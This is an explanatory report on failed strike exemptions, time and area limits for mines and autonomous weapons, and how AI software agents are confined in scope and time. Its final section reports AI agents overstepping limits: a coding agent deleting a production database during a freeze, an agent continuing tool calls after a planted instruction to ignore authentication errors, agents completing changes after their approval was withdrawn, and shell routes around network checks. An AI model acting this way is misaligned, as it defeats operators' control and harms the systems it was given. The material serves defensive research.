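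Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active missile base, according to Sky News' *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe* (2026). The Associated Press reports that the school was inside the same outer wall as a Guard base but fenced off from it. Being on a base or within the same outer wall would not make the school a lawful target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the military failed in its duty to take all feasible precautions, even if it did not intend to hit children.

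One source told The Washington Post that the school was on the target list as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building. The public also does not know who approved the target, how many missiles hit the school, or whether the target came from Maven or from an older entry that Maven passed on.

### Three ways for an exemption to fail

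An exemption can fail because nobody recorded it, because the record did not reach the shooter, or because the record was out of date. Each cause needs a different remedy, since a faster radio link does not correct errors in the list it transmits.

| Fault | Evidence in these cases | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the exemption | Not the main fault in any of the three. It may apply to Minab, if the school was missing from the no-strike list | A search for protected places before the strike, with help from people who know the area |
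| The record did not reach the shooter | Kunduz and World Central Kitchen. At Minab, the analyst's note of 2019 never reached the target developers | An automatic comparison of each target with the list, and proof that the firing unit has read the notice |
| The record was out of date | Minab, where the target database still showed a military building | A rule that an old entry cannot support a strike until someone has checked it again |

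Kunduz is the clearest of the three. The list correctly included the hospital, but the aircraft left without it. The World Central Kitchen strike belongs in the same category, although there the plan had reached the army. The cell also believed that Hamas had taken over the convoy, which would have made the exemption seem void even to an officer who knew about it. If the plan had been better delivered, the cell would have known whose cars these were, but that might not have persuaded a commander who was already sure that there were gunmen inside.

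Minab is mainly a case of an outdated record, but two other failures were also necessary. The correction was in the wrong system, and the right system's warnings about old data did not stop anyone. No public account establishes whether the school was on the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date.

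The same fault had caused a disaster in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times recalls that George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered as staff were spread thin. A second check adds little when its information is also out of date. Tenet testified that the databases meant to protect such buildings still listed the embassy at its former address. Staff who checked the target against them therefore found no conflict.

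### What the inquiries recommended, and what followed

Central Command reported that after Kunduz, American commanders in Afghanistan retrained more than 9,000 people on the rules for attacks. They also required crews to load the no-strike list into an aircraft's systems before take-off, so that crews would still have it if a data link failed. MSF's main request, an inquiry by an independent international commission, needed the consent of the American and Afghan governments and never went ahead.

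The remedy for Kunduz depended on the no-strike list being correct. In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, where Bryant worked, and updating no-strike lists became part of its job. After Hegseth took office in 2025, he cut the centre's staff heavily, which Bryant says ended its work on the lists. That work could have found the school in Minab, though nobody has shown that it would have.

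After the World Central Kitchen strike, Israel promised better coordination with aid groups and markings for their vehicles that thermal cameras could see at night. But in August 2024, at least ten bullets hit a marked World Food Programme vehicle near an Israeli checkpoint in Gaza. The agency said its team had received several clearances to approach the checkpoint. No one has set up the independent commission that World Central Kitchen wanted.

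There are no published recommendations on Minab to carry out. According to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson confirmed on 10 March that the Pentagon would release a full report. The investigating officer submitted a version to Central Command in April. The 25 senators asked for the full report, and a plan to prevent a repetition, by 20 July. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the 3 November elections. It was still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor.

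The delay does practical harm too. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the images and intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. An American official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that the failures went back years and took time to trace. But Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from their interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

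## Can limits of place and time keep an autonomous weapon under human control?

In many of the attacks described so far, a person saw the target, or an image of it, before firing and had a chance to notice that something was wrong. An autonomous weapon removes that chance because, once a person activates it, it selects and attacks targets without any further decision by an operator. That person can still decide where it may operate and for how long. Governments have set such limits for more than a century on mines, which explode without anyone looking at who or what set them off.

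### Mines that stop working by themselves

In the Russo-Japanese War (1904–1905), both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Many broke loose and drifted. Delegates from China, which had stayed out of the war, told the 1907 Hague peace conference that leftover mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese people. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII on naval mines.

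Under this convention, a navy may lay an unanchored contact mine only if the mine becomes harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring. The first rule limits time, and the second in effect limits place, because the mine may stay armed only where its cable holds it.

Both limits have to be built into the mine, because the navy has no other way to enforce them. It cannot recall a drifting mine, soon loses track of it, and cannot warn a fishing boat about it. When a kill box expires, every crew must read a clock and stop firing, whereas a mine with a built-in limit becomes harmless even if the ship that laid it has sunk.

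The convention set much weaker rules for anchored mines. Navies only had to do their utmost to make them harmless after a limited time, and to announce the danger zones as soon as military needs allowed.

In 1996 governments set numerical limits on how long land mines may stay active. The limits are in an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. If an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, at least 90 per cent of the activated mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, so that after 120 days no more than one activated mine in a thousand still works.

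The negotiators expected some self-destructing mines to fail, so they set a permitted failure rate and required a backup mechanism that works differently. An army that scatters 10,000 of these mines may leave up to 1,000 live ones after a month and up to ten after four months. To meet the four-month limit, the backup has to work in 99 of every 100 mines that failed to destroy themselves.

Soldiers may place anti-personnel mines without these mechanisms, but normally only inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor to keep civilians out. A farmer who comes home on the twelfth day may still step on a scattered mine that complies with the protocol. Expiry limits how long a mine can kill people in a field wrongly assumed to be empty, but it does not keep them out of the field.

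### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on weapons that select their own targets, but it does not cover mines. The first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), limited time but not place. Testing and training had to ensure that weapons would complete engagements "in a timeframe consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that could not do so had to end the engagement or seek more input from an operator before continuing.

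The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds a geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". The duty to stop or ask for input was already ten years old, but a weapon must now "obtain" that input rather than "seek" it. This leaves less room for a weapon to request input over a jammed link, receive no reply and carry on.

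Neither version sets a numerical limit like the one-hour limit of 1907. The limits depend on the commander's intentions, so a commander who intends to let a weapon search for targets over a district for twelve hours can comply. The directive is stricter about changes in the surroundings. If developers modify an approved weapon so that its intended environment or targets differ substantially, senior officials must review it again. For example, Pentagon approval for use against ships at sea would not automatically cover use in a harbour town.

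In a June 2026 memorandum on speeding up military use of AI, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that the Pentagon should clarify the directive's definitions and keep the rest. The deadline passed in September, and the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

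### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the CCW, the treaty that contains the mines protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafts the text, and any state can block a decision. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, is unusually specific about place and time. It says states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of targets and the "duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements".

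A kill box has no equivalent to the limit on engagements, which restricts how often a weapon can repeat a mistake while staying within its permitted area and time. A drone that needs new permission after every strike can repeat the mistake far less often than one that needs it after every twenty.

Under other clauses in the same list, states should keep each weapon within "a defined perimeter" and be able to switch it off in good time, or build in a mechanism that destroys or deactivates it. The weapon should also be unable to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement. Otherwise it could in effect redraw its own perimeter. The draft uses "should" for all these measures, but it prohibits using a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires.

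The group met twice in 2026, and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised the text between the sessions. In his opening remarks in August, he described a new draft from June, a draft report from July and further suggestions from August (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September.

Some of the content was cut during the negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and takes part in the talks as an observer, objected in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the July draft no longer restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Austria complained after the session that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important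 paragraphs had been removed, according to a transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was milder, judging that the report understated the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The December wording on duration and area binds no state and is best read as a draft that many states could work with.

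The adopted report also describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that this can include a network whose components change. One sensor might find a vehicle, software elsewhere might confirm the target, and whichever launcher is available might fire. A perimeter is easy to apply to one drone, but for a network, negotiators would have to decide whether it limits the sensor, the launcher or the place where the missile lands. Where the missile lands matters most to people on the ground, and doctrine on no-fire areas already applies to effects as well as to firing.

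States met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

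The expert group has until the end of 2028 to produce a text, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The law of war applies to autonomous weapons as to all others, but no treaty yet sets a maximum time or area for them as Hague Convention VIII did for drifting mines.

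### Carey's proposal: a map that sets the level of autonomy

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, has proposed a way for commanders to apply such limits on a battlefield full of drones. His essay, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, appeared in August 2026 on the law-of-war blog of the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy.

Carey begins by arguing that the rule requiring a person to approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead". The rule depends on a working radio link and an operator with enough time and attention to decide. In Ukraine, he writes, drones have made movement close to suicidal in a belt about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. Jamming regularly cuts the link between drone and operator, and where links survive, operators face more attacks than they can properly review. He accepts that approval can still work in some conditions,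 for example with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. But he thinks an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is merely signing off on what the machine has chosen.

He would therefore move the human decision earlier, to when a commander has time to think. Part of that decision is choosing the weapon's program, which sets what kinds of target it may attack, under what rules and with how much autonomy. Commanders of warships with the Aegis air defence system already choose among preset programs without approving every interception. But an attack drone may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory in one flight. If the commander chooses the program that is safe over the village, the drone loses most of its usefulness elsewhere, and the commander cannot change the program in flight because jamming has cut the link.

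Carey proposes making a weapon's program depend on its location and the time. Each type of weapon first receives certified ratings for how reliably it carries out each program. The commander then divides the area of operations into cells and assigns each one a risk class, a maximum level of autonomy and a time window. Staff load this map into the weapon before launch. During flight, the weapon compares its position and clock with the map and changes its program whenever it crosses a cell boundary or a time window ends.

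If a time window expires or the weapon crosses a boundary without a valid designation, it drops to its most restrictive mode until staff load a new designation. Engineers call this failing closed, which means that a system stops or falls back to its most restricted mode when it reaches a limit or cannot confirm a fact it needs. The table uses the example of an invented drone with a high rating for attacking armoured vehicles in open country and a low rating near buildings.

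| Time | Where the drone is | What its map allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1400 | Over a friendly platoon | No attacks |
| 1406 | Over a village where people live | Only attacks that an operator approves, so none if jamming has cut the link |
| 1410 | Over a cell that the commander has classed as empty of civilians and friendly troops | Attacks on armoured vehicles without approval |
| 1440 | In the same cell, after its window has closed | No attacks until staff load a new designation |

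Every boundary in this scheme has an author, a rating, a time and an expiry. After a wrongful attack, investigators could ask whether the commander classed the cell correctly and whether the testers certified the weapon honestly. That would improve on Minab, where the public still doesn't know who approved the target.

Carey presents his map as an extension of kill boxes and no-fire areas, which already attach a commander's judgement to a place and a period. A pilot in an open kill box must still identify each target, but in Carey's low-risk cell the weapon does so. His scheme is also looser than a no-fire area, where a person must decide on each exception. He would lower the ceiling around a hospital, but a weapon with a high enough rating could still choose targets in that cell by itself.

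### How close to the edge can a drone fly?

A boundary can restrain a weapon only if the weapon can determine which side of it it is on. Carey relies on two instruments that work under jamming, an onboard clock and inertial navigation. Keeping time is easier, since even a cheap clock drifts by only a few seconds a day. An inertial system starts from a known position and adds up its own measured movements, so small errors accumulate during the flight. Carey says engineers can measure this accumulated error. If a weapon's position is too uncertain for a particular cell, nobody should certify the weapon to act autonomously there.

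For a given position error, this precaution rules out a larger share of a small cell than of a large one. Suppose a cell is a square with sides of 9 kilometres, and a drone can measure its position to within 0.5 kilometres. To be sure of staying inside, the drone must keep its estimated position at least 0.5 kilometres from every edge. That leaves an inner square with sides of 8 kilometres, which covers 64 of the cell's 81 square kilometres, or 79 per cent. For a square cell with sides of length L and a position error of up to e, the usable share is ((L − 2e) / L)².

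| Side of the cell | Usable share with 0.1 km of error | With 0.5 km | With 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 km | 96% | 79% | 60% |
| 3 km | 87% | 44% | 11% |
| 1 km | 64% | None | None |

Small cells let a commander separate a village from the fields around it, but they lose the largest share of their usable area when their boundaries are pulled in to allow for position error. No-fire areas around protected places have to grow by the same margin. If a clinic has a no-fire area with a radius of 500 metres, a drone with 500 metres of position error must keep 1 kilometre away, which quadruples the area it has to avoid. Staff must then add a margin for the blast.

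These figures also assume that the error never exceeds 0.5 kilometres. If that is only the typical error (one standard deviation of a normal distribution), a drone whose estimated position is on the edge of the inner square will be outside the cell about one time in six. Tripling the margin cuts this to about one time in 700, but shrinks the inner square to 6 kilometres a side and the usable share to 44 per cent.

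Drift shrinks the usable area as the flight goes on. A drone can correct its position estimate by matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground, until smoke or shelling changes what the camera sees. Satellite signals would also help, but an enemy can fake them. A false signal is worse than none because it shifts the estimate while the drone's stated uncertainty stays small. A drone that relies on that estimate may attack a village that it calculates to be ten kilometres away.

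### A cell that changes after launch

Even a drone that navigates perfectly acts on what staff believed when they loaded its map. Carey's lowest-risk class assumes that a cell contains no civilians and no friendly forces, and armies have repeatedly been wrong about both. He concedes that the real work with designations is "keeping them right as the battle moves", but argues that military staffs already produce the intelligence this needs and that AI will probably become better than people at classifying cells in real time.

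Better intelligence at headquarters does not help a drone that cannot receive it. In the invented case of kill box Heron, the commander closed the box early by radio because a patrol was about to enter. Carey's map is meant for places where the radio doesn't work. Because the limits are loaded before launch, jamming can't affect them, but nobody can correct them afterwards either. If a patrol or a family enters the cell, only the end of the time window protects them.

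Suppose that an event that makes a cell's class wrong happens once every ten hours on average, and that it can happen at any moment. About 5 per cent of cells would be wrongly classed after half an hour, and about 55 per cent after eight hours, which is how long the free-fire area on the Joint Chiefs' sample map is in effect. The rate is invented, and the real one would vary greatly between a desert and a suburb, but the comparison shows why a window should last for one flight and not a whole day.

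Shorter time windows give commanders more decisions to make. Along 100 kilometres of front, the belt Carey describes covers about 5,000 square kilometres, counting both sides. Cells of 9 kilometres by 9 would divide it into about 62. If commanders renewed each cell every half hour, they would make about 120 decisions an hour. With ten headquarters sharing the work, each would make one decision every five minutes, which seems possible. With cells of 3 kilometres by 3, the total rises to about 1,100 an hour, or nearly two a minute for each headquarters.

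Carey would welcome AI-drafted maps as long as a human makes the final designation. He argues that commanders, unlike operators who approve single attacks, can choose cells large enough to review deliberately. But the large, long-lasting cells that are easiest to review are also the ones that go out of date or mix villages with battlefields. If commanders choose small, brief cells and let software classify them, they may end up approving the results in seconds, which is the practice Carey wants to end. Before the strike on Minab, Central Command staff had reportedly expected the Maven software to catch outdated targets.

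Carey also doesn't say what the most restrictive mode means for a drone that is still in the air. It may be too low on battery to fly home, and if it lands with a live warhead, it becomes much like a mine. The mines protocol and the December text address this problem by calling for weapons to destroy or deactivate themselves. Carey's scheme would need a similar rule.

### A target group that scatters

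Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a reconnaissance aircraft finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. The drones arrive twenty minutes later, after the tanks have split up to look for cover. It is unclear whether the directive lets the drones hunt for single tanks that might have belonged to the formation.

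At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank could have gone 10 kilometres in any direction. A circle of that radius covers about 314 square kilometres, nearly four times the area of the 9-kilometre cell. It may also contain other tanks, including friendly ones or wrecks with rescuers around them. The commander decided to attack a particular formation, which no longer exists. According to Just Security, searching for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgement, even if the drones stayed inside the area they were ordered to search.

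Carey's scheme would avoid the question, because the commander authorizes attacks on a class of target within a cell. A drone does not need to know whether a tank was in the original formation. It may attack any enemy tank in an open cell but must leave alone any tank that has driven out. The rule is clear and stops drones from chasing targets into a town. But it turns the commander's decision about some observed vehicles into a decision about every similar vehicle that might be in the cell, including those nobody has seen. That decision can count as judgement only if the commander knows a good deal about the cell.

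### What the user knows about the area

The ICRC's June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* warns that the user of an autonomous weapon probably will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of targets and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. It regards limits of place and time as necessary, but not enough without the others.

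A Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, has described a much looser practice. About two years ago, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut, probably the first people killed this way, according to the Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026). Kokhanovskyy said that AI had identified the targets, and that "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. The area was limited, and the attack may well have been lawful if only soldiers were there. But a person who expects everything in an area to die is relying completely on no one else being there, as artillery officers did in the free-fire zones of Vietnam.

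Carey argues that judgements about a place are a large part of what the law requires. Whether an attack is lawful depends on where civilians are, where the military advantage lies and what a strike there risks. This is a good argument about proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, since a commander can estimate in advance how many people live near a road. It is weaker on distinction, the duty to attack only military targets, because an object can become or stop being a military target without leaving its cell.

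The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. An army may treat the bus as a military target while it transports troops. If a drone receives the bus's description during that time and finds it an hour later, the drone could kill ordinary passengers while staying within its permitted cell and time window. A tank or a military radar is much less likely to become civilian in that hour, which is why the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Some existing weapons come close to this, such as the Israeli Harpy drone, which has been in use since the early 1990s and searches for the emissions of enemy radars.

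Article 36, a British organization that works on weapons policy, has long argued that the size of the area matters because an autonomous weapon strikes whatever fits its target profile, the pattern of shape, heat or signals that triggers an attack. In a small area over a few minutes, a commander may know everything that fits the profile. The number of unknown objects that might fit it grows with the area and the duration. The law also requires commanders to judge each attack, and one launch over a whole province for a day would combine many attacks into a single judgement. On this view, the right limit depends on what the commander knows, so no fixed number of kilometres or minutes would suit every case.

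### Should a machine target people at all?

Both the ICRC and Article 36 would forbid autonomous weapons that target people, however small the area. The ICRC proposed a clause banning any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. The organization finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which these weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. Wounded or surrendering soldiers are protected from attack, and they may be right beside others who are still fighting. The ICRC also expects that police forces and armed groups would get hold of the weapons, whatever rules armies adopted.

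Most of the world's states have already decided that a time limit is not enough for anti-personnel mines, which a person's footstep sets off. In 1997, a year after governments agreed on the 30-day and 120-day limits, many of them signed a separate treaty that bans these mines altogether, including those that destroy themselves. Most states have now joined it. Several of Russia's neighbours have recently left because they want such mines for their own defence, so the balance between military need and civilian risk is still in dispute.

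The American directive does not ban weapons that select people. It exempts some defensive weapons from senior review, but only if they attack objects. An autonomous weapon that kills people therefore needs the approval of three senior officials before development and again before use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Carey does not discuss whether people should be targets, and his "defined target class" could be tanks or infantry.

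Better sensors and tests could eventually answer the objection that machines make too many mistakes about people, and Carey's certified ratings would be a way to measure progress. But the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, object to letting machines target people at all. In a joint statement of August 2026, quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, they called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line". A smaller cell or a shorter window reduces the number of deaths, but someone who holds that view would still find every remaining death unacceptable.

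Surrender is a problem on either view. In Ukraine, soldiers have surrendered to drones by raising their hands to the camera, and operators who saw them held their fire and guided them to captivity. A soldier who does this is protected from that moment. An autonomous drone's map may have been correct two minutes earlier, and its time window may stay open for another half hour, but no commander can redraw a cell around one person who has just dropped a rifle, so the drone would have to recognize the gesture itself.

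## How are AI agents limited in place and time today?

Carey's drone has to act on the map that staff loaded before launch, because jamming cuts it off from its commander. A software agent is usually easier to control, because nearly everything it does passes through a file system, a login service or a network that its operator runs, and any of these can block an action when the agent attempts it. They block the right actions only if the operator has set them up to check the right things and the facts behind the permission are still true.

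### What place and time mean for software

A software agent's place is everything it can reach: files, machines, accounts, network addresses and tools. A tool is a program the agent can call, for example to send an email or run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

Time limits take several forms. A permission can expire at a set time. A maintenance window is a period when staff may change a system, such as Sunday from 2 a.m. to 4 a.m., and a change freeze is a period when nobody may change it. An action budget ends a permission after a set number of actions, however long they take.

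| Limit | Example | What refuses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Write only inside one project folder | The operating system |
| Network addresses | Connect only to approved sites | A firewall or proxy outside the agent's control |
| Accounts | Read one database but never change it | The service that holds the database |
| Tools | Run tests freely, but ask before deleting | The program that carries out the agent's tool calls |
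| Expiry | A credential that lasts 15 minutes | The service that receives the credential |
| Change freeze | No releases from 20 December to 2 January | The release system, if it checks the calendar |
| Action budget | 20 changes, then a new request | The service that counts the changes |

An agent can often reach the same computer by several routes, and a limit on one route does not cover the others. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three command-line agents and found that only their built-in tools for fetching web pages checked the destination. In all three, a shell command could still reach a machine on the internal network. OpenAI's Codex took that route in all five runs.

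A file can also have several names. *LeaseGuard* (2026) describes a broker, a program between the agent and its tools. The broker converts every name to one standard form before it looks up the rules. If it cannot work out what a name refers to, it refuses the request.

### Rules in the instructions and rules in the system

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its instructions, such as "do not touch the production database". The language model reads this rule along with everything else in the task, and it may misapply the rule, lose track of it during a long job, or follow contradictory hostile text on a web page. In 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database during a freeze that its user had declared in the chat.

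A limit will hold when the model makes a mistake only if a program outside the agent's control enforces it. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) reports a small test comparing software guardrails with cryptographic checks. After an operator had ended an agent's permission, the agent received a planted instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only software guardrails around the model, it made 20 more tool calls. When each tool required a valid cryptographic proof, the agent made ten attempts to continue, and all of them failed.

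Some limits look enforced but are not. GitLab, a service for building and releasing software, lets a team enter a freeze period in its settings. During the freeze, GitLab sets a variable that the team's release script can read. If the script doesn't check that variable, the release goes ahead.

The clock also has to be outside the agent. *Ring-0 by Default* lists the lack of a trusted time source as an open problem for current agents, so an instruction to stop at five o'clock may depend on whatever time appears in the agent's text.

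Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organizations to give an agent only the tools and data its task needs; to run risky work, such as executing code, in a closed environment with limited network access; and to be able to take the agent offline. It also recommends human approval at important checkpoints, and warns that people who approve many requests may stop reading them carefully. The advice is sound, but organizations have to work out the engineering themselves.

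### How the system enforces a limit

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict what a program can do. When an agent runs a command, the operating system starts a process with a list of permitted folders and connections, and blocks access to anything else. Any programs the command starts inherit the same restrictions. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, sandboxed commands can by default write only to the working folder and its subfolders, and their network traffic goes through a proxy that allows connections only to approved sites. The commands can read much more of the computer than they can change, so an operator who wants to keep a file secret has to block it separately.

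Permission lists work one level higher, in the program that carries out the agent's tool calls. Claude Code sorts actions into those it allows, those it must ask about and those it denies. Deny rules override the others, just as a no-fire area overrides the kill box around it. These lists are easier to write than sandbox rules, but they may miss a harmful command phrased in an unexpected way.

The agent needs a credential to use accounts on other machines. An issuing service confirms the agent's identity and signs a digital token that specifies what the agent may do and until when. The receiving service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the receiving service may keep accepting a token that the issuer has cancelled early. Deochake gives 15 to 60 minutes as the usual life of such tokens. On Amazon's cloud service, the shortest life a customer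 can request for a role's temporary credentials is 15 minutes.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes tying each token to a secret key that stays in the agent's hardware, so that a stolen token is useless. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wants a broker to issue each credential when a task starts, for that task only, and never beyond a maximum fixed for the whole application. Both proposals narrow what a credential can do, but it can still work for minutes after the reason for it disappears, until it expires.

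An approval gate pauses the agent and shows a person what it is about to do. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) compares what several products do after the person agrees. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, matches approvals to waiting actions by their position in a list. OpenHands, a toolkit for coding agents, runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval or the outside world before the tool runs. OpenAI's toolkit ties each decision to one particular call and its exact arguments. Claude Code's documentation describes a second check of where a file path leads, made when the file is opened. Codex's documentation does not explain what a one-time approval covers.

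### The gap between check and use

A person or program grants permission based on the facts at that moment, but the agent acts later. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. For example, a user approves a command that runs a script, and another program rewrites the script before the command starts. The agent then runs the command the user approved, but the command now does something else. A kill box has the same weakness when a patrol enters it after it has opened.

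Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security flaws, since fixed, from the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five of them, the product kept honoring an approval after circumstances had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments the user could not see. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the collection shows what kinds of mistake occur but not how common they are across the industry.

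Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization. The service that makes a change permanent also checks the permission, and does both in one indivisible step so nothing can happen in between. It checks that the approval is still in force, the facts behind it still hold, any earlier steps have finished, the request is exactly the one approved, and the agent may still use this route.

All the evidence must also belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a customer's ticket. Somebody updates the ticket to version 8, and the manager approves a change to that version but then withdraws the second approval. A careless check might let the change through because the first approval is still live and the second matches the current version, even though no live approval covers version 8.

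When one service holds the approval and another holds the data, no single step can check both. Instead, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that covers one exact change and expires soon. Withdrawing the approval after the reservation is issued may be too late to stop the change, so this method shortens the gap between checking the approval and making the change but does not eliminate it.

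#### Do agents notice that permission has gone?

Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks, such as updating tickets, and told them they could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task without permission when nothing stopped it. Claude Fable 5 has lower totals because its provider's security filter refused some of its runs.

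| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Without a signal, an agent often had no way to learn of the change. But in 14 of the 36 cases it could have found the change with its ordinary reading tools, and the four models with complete results still went ahead in 8 to 13 of those 14. The stronger models obeyed nearly every notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent to check for such changes, even when its instructions make clear that they matter.

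When the receiving service made the final check, no unauthorized change got through. This was guaranteed, because the service and the researcher's scoring used the same rule. Two other results are more informative: the service refused no legitimate changes, and agents could often carry on after a refusal. In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet lost permission to publish to the live system in 12 runs. When the service checked only the state of the code, the agent published anyway in all 12. With the full check, no agent published to the live system, and in 11 runs the agent published to a test system instead, as its instructions allowed.

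The check typically added less than a millisecond to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. It caused more problems for agents working in parallel. When 16 workers held approvals for the same version of one record, the first change produced a new version, so the service refused the other 15.

Checking the outside world takes longer. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker that compares the live state of a cloud system with the expected one before it issues a credential for a change. On Amazon's cloud, this comparison took 85 of the 137 milliseconds that the broker added. After an operator cancelled permissions, the broker took up to 5.2 seconds to start rejecting every request, because it checked for cancellations only every five seconds. An agent making ten changes a second could make 52 in that time. If the broker lost contact with the cancellation service, it rejected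 requests once its last copy of the cancellation list expired.

### Authority leases

An authority lease gives an agent permissions that are limited in scope and expire after a set time or number of actions. Many agents keep permissions for much longer than they need them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memories and credentials between tasks, and found much more research on how agents collect and retrieve these than on how agents give them up.

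Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give the most exact definition of a lease. It has five parts: a goal *g*, a phase of the work *p*, a set of resources *R*, a set of permitted types of effect *E*, and an action budget *τ*. One lease is within another if it is equal or narrower in every part:

*L′ ≤ L* when *g′* and *p′* fall within *g* and *p*, *R′ ⊆ R*, *E′ ⊆ E* and *τ′ ≤ τ*.

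In this invented example, all three leases have the same goal:

| Part | Main agent | Sub-agent A | Sub-agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Testing | Testing | Testing |
| Resources | Source folder, test folder | Test folder | Test folder, password file |
| Effects | Read, write | Read | Read |
| Action budget | 40 | 10 | 5 |

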